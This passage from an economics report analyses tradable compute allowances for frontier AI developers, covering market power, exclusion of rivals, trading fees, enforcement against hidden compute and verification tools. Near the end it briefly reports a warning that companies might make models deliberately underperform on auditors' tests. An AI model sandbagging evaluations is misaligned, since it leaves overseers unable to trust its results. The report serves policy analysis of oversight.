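An auction of, say, three training permits a year could favour the developers that expect the largest profits over those least likely to cause a disaster. Developers that think the danger is small would probably bid the most.

Whether a developer's beliefs about the danger affect its bid depends on who would suffer the loss. If a disaster would hurt every developer equally and others would use any allowance that one declined, neither those beliefs nor h_i·Q affects the bid. Even a developer convinced that AI will probably kill everyone has no reason to bid less for an allowance that someone else would use just as dangerously. Its beliefs matter if the allowance might otherwise go unsold, which is more likely when there are only a few large allowances.

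Optimistic developers do bid more when they would bear the loss themselves. Suppose each unit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs its user $15 billion, an expected loss of $15 million. If all three developers know this, they use 70, 50 and 30 units, and allowances cost $15 million each. If C instead thinks the chance is zero, the price rises to $20 million and they use 65, 45 and 40. C's mistake reduces total value by $75 million, regardless of who started with the allowances. The harm is greater if optimistic developers are also careless. If each unit C uses creates three times as much public risk as a unit used by the others, as in the earlier example, total public risk rises from 210 to 230.

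A developer may also trust its own safeguards but not its rivals', and so see buying their allowances as a way to protect everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" in which players hold different beliefs about the risk of misaligned AI. It suggests that these differences could arise rationally, because some developers invest more in safety research than others. A developer that really is safer would be right to bid more, but several developers could each believe they were the safest, and at most one would be correct.

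Making developers liable for accidents does not correct their beliefs, since C would ignore a penalty it never expected to pay. Compulsory insurance would work better, because an insurer that charged C $15 million per unit would make C act on the insurer's estimate instead of its own, and the market would return to 70, 50 and 30. Nobody could collect on an insurance policy after human extinction, so for that risk developers would have to pay in advance the people they endangered, and someone would still have to estimate the risk to set the payment.

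The regulator could also let developers bid only if they passed an independent safety assessment. If C failed, A and B would use 85 and 65 units. In the original market, excluding C would cut total risk from 210 to 150 and total value from $8,650 million to $7,975 million, so it would be worthwhile if each unit of risk did more than about $11 million of harm. Risk weights would be less drastic, because C could keep using its most valuable units, but the regulator would have to measure C's risk rather than just decide whether it passed.

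### Wealth and borrowing limits

In the earlier example of a borrowing limit, C could raise only $500 million and used 20 units instead of 30. With 5 free allowances it would use about 24 units, and with 10 about 27. With 14 it would use the full 30, because it could afford to buy the rest at $30 million each. Free allowances beyond 14 would make C richer without changing how much compute anyone used.

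Lenders might accept unused allowances as collateral, but C has to surrender them once it has used the compute, perhaps before its new model has earned anything. The regulator could let developers pay for auctioned allowances in instalments, though it would bear the loss if a developer went bankrupt. A cloud company could buy the allowances and include their cost in the price of its compute. That would help C unless the cloud company also trained competing models and preferred to keep the allowances for itself.

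Money also limits how well people can protect themselves. In the training-run auction, C needed $250 million just to stop A from getting the permit. Jehiel and colleagues assume that buyers' incomes do not affect what they will pay, but a poor country that would lose a great deal in a disaster might be unable to pay anything close to its expected loss.

A borrowing limit can also help by restraining an overly optimistic developer. In the accident example, C used 40 units because of its mistaken belief, but would have used 30 with accurate beliefs. If C had no free allowances and could raise only $500 million, the price would be about $16 million and C would use about 32 units. Before giving a developer that is short of cash free allowances or credit, a regulator would therefore want to know whether investors had overlooked a good project or had seen risks that the developer was ignoring.

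## What happens when only a few developers trade?

A permit scheme for frontier AI might have fewer than ten traders. The AI safety laws of California and New York put their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the Californian law. It also says no current model exceeds the compute threshold, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists xAI's Grok-3 as the first to do so, in February 2025.

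A lower threshold would bring in more companies. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from a dozen developers that were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass that threshold within months. The European Commission has sent requests for information to more than thirty AI companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), though some of its questions concerned copyright.

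Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading American developers had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
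| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges for the top two developers overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Chinese developers are missing because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American ones so far.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. These five score about 2,200. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. But a developer's power over the price of allowances depends on how many it needs to buy or sell, so a large share of compute doesn't by itself give it that power.

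### When one developer can move the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one firm knows that it affects the price of permits. In the three-developer example, with its invented figures and its cap of 150, let A be that firm, while B and C still take the price as given. At a price of p million dollars, B wants 80 − p units and C wants 60 − p, so A gets what is left:

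x_A = 150 − (80 − p) − (60 − p) = 10 + 2p.

To use one more unit, A has to push the price up by half a million dollars, and it pays the higher price on every allowance it buys. If A starts with e_A allowances, it therefore stops where

100 − x_A = p + (x_A − e_A)/2.

The last term is the extra cost of all the other allowances A is buying. If A is selling, the term is negative, because using another unit itself raises the price of those it sells. Substituting 10 + 2p for x_A gives

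p = (170 + e_A)/8.

The initial allocation dropped out of a price-taking developer's decision, but here it helps to set the price.

| A's initial allowances | Price ($ million) | Units used by A, B and C | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 52.5, 58.75, 38.75 | 8,420 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 65, 52.5, 32.5 | 8,631 |
| 70 | 30 | 70, 50, 30 | 8,650 |
| 110 | 35 | 80, 45, 25 | 8,575 |
| 150 | 40 | 90, 40, 20 | 8,350 |

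If A starts with 50 allowances, it buys 15 instead of the 20 it would buy in a competitive market. This lowers the price and makes A $25 million better off, while B and C together lose about $44 million. If A starts with 110, it sells 30 instead of 40, which raises the price. Only an initial allocation of 70 gives the efficient outcome, because A then has no need to trade and no reason to move the price. How the regulator divides the remaining allowances between B and C does not affect this result.

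Montgomery's 1972 proof in *Markets in licenses* assumed competition. According to *Enforcing Transferable Permit Systems in the Presence of Market Power*, Hahn was the first to show that the proof's main results generally fail without competition. The paper adds that final emissions are never completely independent of the initial allocation in that case.

The loss from this failure can be small, though. In the example, the lost value is 3(e_A − 70)²/64 million dollars, so it grows with the square of the regulator's mistake. Missing by 20 allowances costs $19 million, about 0.2% of the total value, while missing by 80 costs $300 million. A regulator can't know the figure of 70 in advance, but a reasonable guess would avoid most of the loss.

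### When every developer can move the price

Godal, an economist at the University of Bergen, calls Hahn's model the workhorse for imperfect permit markets. The model fits AI only loosely, because two or more developers are close to the top and none of the five is small enough to ignore its effect on the price.

Suppose instead that A, B and C each tell the market how many allowances they want at every price, and all of them know that their requests affect the price. Each then holds back a little, which makes the price more sensitive to everyone else's requests. With n developers whose marginal values fall at the same rate as in the example, each stops where

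v_i′(x_i) = p + (x_i − e_i)/(n − 2).

With three developers, buying one more unit raises the price by $1 million, twice as much as in Hahn's version. From an equal split of 50 each, A ends with 60 units, B with 50 and C with 40. The price is still $30 million, but A and C trade only half as much as they should. Total value is $8,550 million, a loss of $100 million, which is a quarter of what trade could have added. From the lopsided split of 110, 40 and 0, the developers end with 90, 45 and 15 units, and the loss is $325 million.

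When n developers participate, they trade a fraction (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the efficient amount. Five developers trade three quarters of it and lose about 6% of the possible gains from trade. With only two developers the fraction is zero, so they would have to negotiate directly. These figures assume that every developer responds equally to price and cares only about its own compute and the cost of allowances, not about what its rivals do with their compute.

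### Buying allowances to shut out a rival

A developer can also use the permit market to damage a competitor. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights*, studied a dominant firm that buys permits, or refuses to sell them, to raise its rivals' costs. The rivals then produce less, and the dominant firm can charge its own customers more.

Suppose A can set the price of allowances and, as in the earlier case, also loses $15 million in profit for each unit that B and C use. If A starts with 50 allowances, it wants to buy fewer to keep the price down but more to hurt its rivals. These motives nearly cancel out, and A uses 72.5 units, which is closer to the efficient 70 than the 65 it uses when it cares only about its allowance costs. If A starts with 110, both motives lead it to keep allowances. It uses 87.5 units, and the compute produces $230 million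 less value than in the efficient outcome, compared with $75 million less when A cares only about its allowance costs.

Driving C out altogether would be much more expensive. C stops using compute when allowances reach $60 million each, and at that price B still uses 20 units. A would have to hold the other 130, although it could use only 100 profitably. If the allowances were split equally at the start, A would end up about $3,775 million worse off than if it bought only what it needed, and C would receive $3,000 million for its 50 allowances. If A started with all 150, exclusion would cost it only $1,150 million and C would get nothing. A large free allocation to a leading developer therefore makes excluding rivals much cheaper.

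AI developers fit this model in several ways. They compete for many of the same customers, particularly in programming. A developer without enough allowances for compute can only try to make its algorithms more efficient, whereas a power station without enough allowances can often install equipment to cut its emissions. A developer's competitors could also end up holding the allowances it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to an estimate by Epoch AI. If a law required data-centre owners to hold the allowances, Anthropic would depend partly on those held by Google, which trains rival models.

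However, rivals already rent compute to each other on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 made up about half of the compute that xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, had at the end of 2025. A developer determined to keep compute from its competitors would not have made that deal. But xAI was also expanding Colossus 2, so it could replace much of what it rented out. Under a fixed cap, a developer that sold an allowance could replace it only by buying one from someone else.

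Excluding a rival is also less profitable if its customers can switch to another supplier. If C left the market and its users moved to a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) outside the cap, A would gain little from the money it spent excluding C.

### When developers don't know each other's values

Two developers can fail to make a deal that would benefit both, even if neither wants to hurt the other. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller with one item and a single possible buyer, either of whom may refuse to take part. Each knows what the item is worth to itself but not to the other. The two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can then guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the item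 more, unless someone outside the deal subsidises it.

Suppose B owns a permit for one large training run and C might buy it. The permit is worth between $0 and $600 million to each, with every value equally likely. B names an asking price and C makes an offer, and if the offer is at least the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. B has a reason to ask for more than the permit is worth to it, and C has a reason to offer less. In the equilibrium that serves them best, B asks for two thirds of its value plus $150 million, and C offers two thirds of its value plus $50 million. If the permit is worth $300 million to B and $400 million to C, B asks for $350 million and C offers about $317 million, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $100 million.

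B and C trade only when C values the permit at least $150 million more than B does. On average they obtain about $84 million of a possible $100 million in gains, and for these ranges no unsubsidised procedure does better. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute $100 million on average, which equals the entire possible gain from trade.

The initial allocation now has a lasting effect. B and C are equally likely to value the permit more, but whichever starts with it keeps it 72% of the time. The independence property fails here even though no firm is dominant, because developers keep their business plans private.

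The theorem doesn't apply if everyone knows that the buyer has the higher value. If B's permit were certainly worth less than $300 million to B and more than $400 million to C, both would always accept a fixed price of $350 million. The theorem also concerns only two parties. In a market with many traders, a developer who exaggerates has little effect on the price and may miss a good trade.

Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, showed that partners who share an asset can trade efficiently without a subsidy if their initial shares are equal or close enough to equal. They assumed that the partners' values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution, and that the whole asset should go to whoever values it most. For two developers with the values above, each initial share has to be between about 21% and 79%.

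Shared ownership helps because a developer with half the permit doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling. If it overstates its value, it may have to buy at a high price, and if it understates it, it may have to sell too cheaply. In one procedure that works, both developers bid, and the higher bidder takes the permit and pays the other developer half of the winning bid. Each does best to bid two thirds of its value. In the case where the sale failed, B would bid $200 million and C about $267 million, so C would get the permit and pay B about $133 million. That is less than the $150 million B's half share was worth to it, so B might regret taking part. But before seeing C's bid, B could expect an average of $175 million from the procedure, so it would agree to it.

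Equal shares are less suitable when one developer is known to have more valuable uses for compute. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2011 that efficient trade is still possible if each party starts with the share it would receive on average in the efficient outcome. If A were expected to have the best use for a permit 60% of the time, it could start with a 60% share. In Hahn's model, too, A should start with about as many allowances as it would use in the efficient outcome.

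### Remedies and what they cost

A holding limit caps how many allowances one developer may own. In Hahn's version of the example, a limit of 80 would let A hold its efficient 70 units but stop it from collecting the 130 allowances it needs to drive out C. If A started with all 150, the limit would force it to sell at least 70, and the loss of value would fall from $300 million to $75 million. Under an equal split, a limit of 60 would do more harm than good, because it would keep A below its efficient use and cost $75 million, four times as much as A's market power did. Among the five American developers, a 25% limit would constrain OpenAI, given its estimated share, and perhaps Google DeepMind. The limit would also have to count allowances that a developer banked earlier or held through a subsidiary or cloud provider.

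Frequent auctions make it harder to corner the market. If the regulator sold a quarter of the year's allowances every three months, a developer trying to exclude a rival would have to outbid it four times. But a developer might not want to start a long training run without knowing it could buy enough allowances to finish. Frequent auctions also make it easier for the same few bidders to keep prices down by tacit agreement.

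An auction doesn't remove a large buyer's power either. If A starts with nothing and all 150 allowances are for sale, it limits its purchases to push the price down to $21.25 million. Total value is then $230 million below the best outcome, a larger loss than when allowances are given out free in equal shares, and the regulator collects about $3,190 million instead of $4,500 million. A minimum price of $30 million would fix both problems in the example. A minimum of $35 million would leave 15 allowances unsold and lose nearly $490 million in value.

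The regulator could also reserve some allowances for new developers, so that an incumbent could not buy them all. If it reserved 15 and no newcomer appeared, leaving them unused would again cost nearly $490 million, even if the other 135 went to their best uses. Releasing unclaimed allowances later in the year would recover some of that value, though possibly too late for a large training run. The regulator would also need to check that applicants were real developers, not shell companies that incumbents had set up. A ban on reselling reserved allowances would discourage such fraud, but would also prevent an entrant from selling allowances it turned out not to need.

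By the formula above, covering a dozen equally responsive developers would reduce the loss to less than 1% of the possible gains from trade, and covering thirty would reduce it to about 0.1%. Adding a dozen tiny firms to the existing five would help much less, because their combined purchases and sales would hardly affect the price.

The largest pool of extra traders lies outside frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements for social media. A cap on all AI compute would make the allowance market harder to corner, but it would also let frontier developers buy allowances from the companies running those other systems. Total compute would stay the same, but more of it would go to more dangerous work unless the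 regulator gave that work a higher risk weight or a separate cap. A separate cap would again leave the frontier developers trading only with each other.

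## What does verification cost, and how does that change the result?

A cap of 150 units only works if someone checks how much compute each developer uses. The regulator has to pay for these checks under any cap, including one that gives every developer a fixed limit and bans trading. In the three-developer example, which uses invented figures, trade adds $400 million of value compared with fixed limits of 50 units each. If inspectors cost $60 million a year with or without trade, trade still adds $400 million, so the expense may be a reason not to have a cap but isn't a reason to ban trade.

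Trading also has costs. Buyers and sellers must search and bargain, as Coase described, and someone must confirm that the seller owns the allowances and record the transfer. In *Transaction Costs and Markets for Pollution Control* (Resources, 1995), the economist Robert Stavins groups these costs into search, bargaining, and monitoring and enforcement, and notes that the government usually pays for the monitoring.

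An electronic registry can record transfers of identical allowances very cheaply. Transfers cost more if the regulator has to approve each one, for instance to enforce a holding limit or to keep allowances from a developer that failed a safety assessment. According to Stavins, administrative requirements eliminated nearly all the potential gains from trading water-pollution permits on Wisconsin's Fox River.

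Some economists use the term "transaction costs" more broadly. Gary Libecap includes the costs of defining and enforcing rights as well as exchanging them. Some of these costs arise under any cap, whether or not allowances can be traded, so a high figure on his definition would not show that trading is expensive.

### How a trading fee changes the outcome

Without trading costs, A, B and C end up using 70, 50 and 30 units whatever they start with. In *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits*, Stavins (1995) asked whether this still holds when trading costs money.

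Suppose every unit traded carries a fee of $10 million. At an equal split, another unit is worth $50 million to A and $10 million to C, so both gain from a trade. After 15 units the values are $35 million and $25 million. The difference now equals the fee, so they stop, with A holding 65 units and C holding 35. B values another unit at $30 million. It doesn't trade, because buying from C would cost at least $35 million with the fee and selling to A would bring in at most $25 million after it.

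The fees come to $150 million, and the five trades that no longer happen would have been worth $25 million. Trade is therefore worth $225 million instead of $400 million. The total loss is larger than the fees, as Stavins says it usually will be.

| Initial allocation (A, B, C) | Units traded | Final use | Fees ($ million) | Total value after fees ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 15 | 65, 50, 35 | 150 | 8,475 |
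| 40, 50, 60 | 25 | 65, 50, 35 | 250 | 8,375 |
| 70, 50, 30 | 0 | 70, 50, 30 | 0 | 8,650 |
| 66, 50, 34 | 0 | 66, 50, 34 | 0 | 8,634 |
| 110, 40, 0 | about 33 | about 77, 47, 27 | 333 | 8,283 |

Stavins concluded that the initial allocation doesn't affect final use if the cost of trading one more unit is the same for large and small deals. The first two rows fit this conclusion, but the others show that it holds only across initial allocations that leave the same developers buying and the same developers selling. A ends with 65 units if it has to buy and about 77 if it has to sell. A developer that doesn't trade keeps what it was given, so if B had started with 52 units instead of 50, and C with 48, B would have used 52.

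The fee per unit may also depend on the size of the deal. In a single deal between A and C, for example, the fee might start at zero and rise by $0.5 million with each unit. If each starts with 50 units, they trade 16 and A ends with 66. If A starts with 40 and C with 60, they trade 24 and A ends with 64, further from the efficient 70. Stavins thinks rising fees are unlikely unless each deal also has a high fixed cost, because traders could otherwise split a large deal into several small ones.

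When fees fall with each unit, a worse starting allocation leads to a better final allocation. If the fee starts at $20 million and falls by $0.4 million with each unit, A ends with 62.5 units from the equal split but 65 from the worse start. But the developers pay more in fees from the worse start, so they are poorer overall.

A flat charge per deal is the extreme version of a falling fee, and it may be the most realistic for AI, because lawyers and regulators do much the same work for a small deal as for a large one. If the charge were $150 million, A and C would trade 20 units from the equal split, because the trade would gain them $400 million. But if A started with 60 units and C with 40, trading would gain them only $100 million, so they would not trade.

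### Are these costs large for AI?

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, apply Coase's point that the allocation of rights affects efficiency when there are transaction costs. They call these costs "substantial" in the AI industry and conclude that the initial allocation of access to AI compute matters for efficiency as well as fairness.

But they estimate the cost of running chips, not of trading an allowance. They put the cost of one training run on 3,000 rented GPUs at about $1.6 million, with roughly 30% of it going to hardware failures and upkeep, and say that a provider that manages the whole system can save 20–25%. A developer that buys an allowance doesn't take over anyone else's machines, so it avoids most of these problems. The argument is therefore more convincing for access to working compute than for permits under a cap.

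The $10 million fee in the example is a third of the price of an allowance. If it were 1%, A would end with 69.85 units instead of 70, and the fees would total about $6 million. In a later article for Grist, Stavins described transaction costs as trivial in the American markets for lead in petrol and sulphur dioxide. He was least confident about permit markets with few trades. An AI market with five traders might do worse than the lead and sulphur dioxide markets, since each deal could involve months of bargaining between rivals.

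### When cheating pays

A developer can avoid the cost of allowances altogether by using compute that it doesn't report. If the price of an allowance is p, the chance of detection is π and the fine per missing allowance is f, a developer that cares only about its expected profit complies if

p ≤ πf.

If an allowance costs $30 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to be at least $300 million per unit to deter violations. If a developer that is caught must also buy the missing allowances, as in the European carbon market, $270 million is enough.

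The initial allocation drops out of this decision too. A developer that starts with e allowances, ends up holding ℓ and uses x units has an expected payoff of

v(x) − p(ℓ − e) − πf(x − ℓ).

Free allowances add p·e to the developer's payoff whether or not it cheats. They don't make it more honest, because it can still get $30 million by selling any allowance it fails to surrender.

Stranlund and Dhanda (1999), in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*, used this kind of model to ask how a regulator with a limited budget should divide its inspections to minimize violations. They found no reason to watch one type of firm more closely than another, because all firms face the same permit price and so have the same incentive to cheat. But a regulator of AI would also care about harm. If a hidden unit at C creates three times as much risk as one at A, C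 deserves more attention.

The fine also has to rise with the allowance price. In the earlier example where compute turned out to be worth more than expected, allowances rose to $45 million, so a fine of $300 million would be too low at the same chance of detection. Stranlund and Chavez (2000), in *Effective enforcement of a transferable emissions permit system with a self-reporting requirement*, suggest tying the penalty to the permit price so that the regulator doesn't have to increase monitoring when the price rises. In this example, a fine of ten times the allowance price would achieve that.

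### How trading changes who wants to cheat

Under fixed limits of 50, a hidden unit is worth $50 million to A, $30 million to B and $10 million to C. With a fine of $300 million, the regulator needs a 17% chance of catching A to deter it from hiding a unit, 10% for B and 3% for C. With trading, a hidden unit is worth $30 million to each developer, so the regulator needs a 10% chance of catching each.

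If the chance of detection is 10% for all three developers, A would break a fixed limit by using 20 hidden units, but it would comply in a market because it could buy those units for $30 million each.

The opposite can happen with C. Suppose C's data centre is hard to inspect and the chance of catching a violation is only 4%, so its expected fine is $12 million per unit. Under a fixed limit C complies, since another unit is worth only $10 million to it. In a market, C would do better to sell all 50 of its allowances and use 48 units without any. A and B then use 85 and 65 units, and the price falls to $15 million. Total use is 198 units instead of 150. If C's compute is three times as risky as A's and B's, total risk rises from 210 to 294.

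The market also no longer puts compute where it is worth most, because another unit is worth $15 million to A and B but only $12 million to C. Malik (1990), in *Markets for Pollution Control when Firms Are Noncompliant*, found that permit markets with cheating firms stay efficient only under fairly stringent conditions. The extra cost of checking can even outweigh the gains from trade. Chavez, Villena and Stranlund (2008) compared the costs of enforcing a permit market and enforcing separate limits for each firm, and suggested that ordinary emissions trading might not be cost-effective once enforcement is included. A regulator that sets separate limits can reduce the temptation to cheat by giving looser limits to the firms that are hardest to inspect, whereas all firms in a market face the same price.

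In two situations, the initial allocation affects who cheats. The first is a market with a trading fee. With a $10 million fee, A saves $35 million by hiding a unit instead of buying an allowance for it, while C gains $25 million by hiding a unit and selling the allowance. If the chance of detection is 10%, it takes a fine of $350 million to deter A and $250 million to deter C. If the initial allocation made A the seller, the smaller fine would be enough to deter A.

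Enforcement is also harder when one developer can move the market price. According to Chavez and Stranlund (2003), van Egteren and Weber found in 1996 that a dominant firm's market power is likely to affect whether every other firm complies. In Hahn's version of the example, A pushes the price to $35 million if it starts with 110 allowances and to $40 million if it starts with all 150. The fine needed to deter B and C rises with the price, from $300 million to $350 million in the first case and $400 million in the second. Giving A too many allowances would therefore make the cap harder to enforce on everyone else.

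### Fines that a developer can't pay

If the fine is $300 million per unit and C hides all 30 units that it would use in the efficient outcome, it owes $9 billion when caught. But if C has only $3 billion to lose, it pays $3 billion and goes bankrupt. Hiding the units saves it $900 million, while a 10% chance of losing $3 billion costs it $300 million on average. C therefore expects to gain by cheating, and doubling the fine would not change this because C already cannot pay the full amount.

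The fine still deters small violations, because C could pay it in full, but it fails to deter large ones, which matter most. To stop C from hiding all 30 units, the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection to 30%.

Free allowances would help a little, because they give C more to lose. If C received 50 of them, worth $1.5 billion, a 20% chance of detection would be enough, as long as C hadn't already paid the money out to shareholders. So the initial allocation affects what developers do, and as with borrowing limits, the effect comes from a lack of money.

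The regulator could demand a deposit before a large training run, though this would make things harder for a developer that is short of cash. It could also suspend the developer's right to train, seize its chips or make executives personally liable. These penalties could still deter a company with little money but a valuable model. They would work less well on a developer that expected a secret training run to put it permanently ahead of its rivals.

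### What inspectors can check now

The 10% chance of detection is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the inspectors' tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such tools and rates each on a four-point scale from usable now to speculative. The cost column below gives the figures Ansari reports.

| What an inspector wants to know | Method | Readiness | Reported cost |
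|---|---|---|---|
| How many chip-hours a cloud customer used | The provider's billing records | Usable now | None |
| Whether a job is AI training | Software that classifies workloads | Usable now if the customer cooperates | None |
| Where a chip is | Timing signals between the chip and servers at known locations | Near-term | Under $1 million over several years |
| How many FLOP a chip has performed | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Needs research | None |
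| Whether a declared run used the declared compute | Saved copies of the model from which an inspector can repeat parts of the training | Needs research | None |
| Whether there is an undeclared data centre | Power records and infrared images | Usable now for rough checks | None |

The figure for chip location covers only setting up and maintaining the system, which uses several dozen servers to measure how long a chip takes to respond. Ansari says the review doesn't assess the economic costs of the hardware, so readers can't use it to work out the total cost of verifying a compute cap.

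Workload classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them on jobs disguised as other work. Similarly, no published study measures how often an inspector using power readings would mistake other computing, such as a climate simulation, for AI training. A cap on all AI compute would depend less on these tools than a cap on training alone, because the inspector would still have to separate AI from other computing but not training from inference.

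Developers could also split a training run among several cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, could have been hidden as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Splitting would defeat a rule that applies only above a threshold, such as Christoph's permits for high-stakes runs, but not a cap that requires an allowance for every unit of compute, because 58 small runs use as much compute as one large run. The regulator would still need to add up each developer's use across providers.

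To find hidden chips, the regulator could keep a registry that tracks every chip from the factory to a declared data centre. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so registering new chips would be manageable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that developers could still rent data centres in countries that don't take part.

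A meter on every chip would solve more of these problems, but it isn't ready. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were built to find faults, and a chip's owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure system, then four more years for enough of the new chips to spread. Governments can require such meters only while a few firms make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari suggests that this may end between about 2032 and 2036.

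Ansari argues that protection against companies doesn't have to be perfect, as long as getting around it costs more than complying. The same test applies to fines. Rival governments are harder to guard against because they have laboratories that can take a chip apart. Ansari recommends guarding against them with hardware on which tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later.

The UN board is fairly optimistic about basic checks. It says inspectors can verify the amount and location of compute, and its division between training and inference, either now or in the near future. It is much less certain about hardware that rival states would trust. At one extreme, experts estimate that such hardware would take tens of millions of dollars and two years before production at scale; at the other, they consider it impossible. These estimates exclude the yearly cost of inspectors and do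 not address trading.

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

### Auditors inside the companies

AI Futures Project thinks the auditors it wants to place inside companies could enforce limits within the United States without new hardware. If penalties were harsh enough, interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient. The group would also develop software that proves what a computer has run, which a company could probably defeat only by tampering with machines in its own data centres. Agreements with other countries would need stronger hardware, because a government has more ways to cheat than a company.

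AI Futures Project doesn't estimate the cost of these auditors. As a rough guide with invented figures, paying 20 auditors at each of five companies $500,000 a year per auditor would cost $50 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic agreed to pay for xAI's compute, so salaries are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Companies may worry more about their secrets, since an auditor who can see everything could later work for a competitor.

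AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some of the verification, because a company could wipe the systems' memories afterwards. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when the systems share the same blind spots. They expect human time for checking to become the main limit as AI does more of the work. Shared blind spots are less of a problem for counting compute than for assessing a model's risk, because auditors can compare the AI's compute total with billing records and power meters but have no similar way to check its risk assessment.

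If auditors already count compute, verification would add little to the cost of trading. They would compare a developer's compute use with the number of allowances in its account, whether the developer had bought them or received them free.

### Why a risk weight is harder to verify than compute

In his 1995 article in Resources, Stavins ranked permit systems by how difficult they are to run. Systems that limit an input, such as the lead in petrol, are the simplest. Limits on emissions are harder, and limits on people's exposure or risk are harder still. At the time, governments had set up markets in inputs and emissions, but none in risk. A cap on compute limits an input, while risk weights would move the market toward the harder end of his ranking.

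An inspector can verify compute by counting operations that chips have already performed, but a risk weight depends on what a model can do and how it will behave. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify. AI Futures Project warns that a company might deliberately make its models do badly on auditors' tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this. Even with accurate results, an assessor would have to decide how dangerous a given level of ability is and how much the developer's safeguards reduce that danger.

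If a developer's risk weight is set too low, total risk can exceed the cap even when every developer surrenders all the allowances it owes. In the risk-weighted market with a cap of 210, suppose an assessor gives C a weight of 2 instead of its true weight of 3. A, B and C then use 85, 65 and 30 units. The registry records 210 units of risk, but the true total is 240. If C had to buy all its allowances, the mistake would be worth about $270 million to it. C would gain just as much by persuading the assessor to assign the lower weight as by improving its safeguards enough to deserve it.

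AI Futures Project expects companies to put this kind of pressure on assessors, and admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist it. It adds that corruption is easier to catch when the rule concerns compute. An auditor who ignores a hidden training run has broken a clear rule, but nobody may be able to prove that an assessor who chose a weight of 2 was biased. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, already collects information from several companies for its Frontier Risk Report. However, a market in risk would require numerical estimates of risk, and one such report contains none.

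A rough weight can still be better than none. With a weight of 2 for C, the market produces $9,325 million of value at a true risk of 240, compared with $9,136 million under plain allowances at the same risk. But if the assessor confused A with C and gave them weights of 3 and 1, value would fall to about $7,600 million at a true risk of 214. Plain allowances produce $8,650 million at almost the same risk. Weights are useful if assessors can reliably tell which developers are riskier, even if they don't know exactly how much riskier.

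The regulator could also base the weights on things that are easier to observe. Montero (2002), in *Trading quasi-emission permits*, studied cities with so many small sources of air pollution that a regulator can't measure what each one emits. The regulator can see what equipment each source uses, and Montero shows that a permit market based on this information can do better than conventional regulation. For AI, the weight could depend on whether a developer has specific security measures and lets outside auditors see its models. Developers would then have a financial reason to adopt the listed measures, but not to reduce risks that the list left out.

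## Has the starting allocation mattered in existing permit markets?

No government has set up a market in AI allowances, so the evidence has to come from pollution markets. Companies that receive more allowances in these markets usually emit more, but this doesn't by itself show that the starting allocation matters. Regulators often give out allowances in proportion to past emissions, and a company that polluted heavily before a scheme began will probably do so afterwards.

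The same pattern would appear in the invented three-developer example. Suppose the regulator divided the 150 allowances in proportion to what each developer used before the cap. A, B and C would receive 62.5, 50 and 37.5, and after trade they would use 70, 50 and 30. Developers that received more allowances would use more compute, even though any other split would have led to the same final use.

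To tell whether receiving more allowances causes companies to emit more, researchers need a change in allowances that is unrelated to the companies' own plans. A lottery would be ideal. No regulator has distributed a whole cap by lottery, but one in Southern California accidentally came close.

### A partial lottery in Los Angeles

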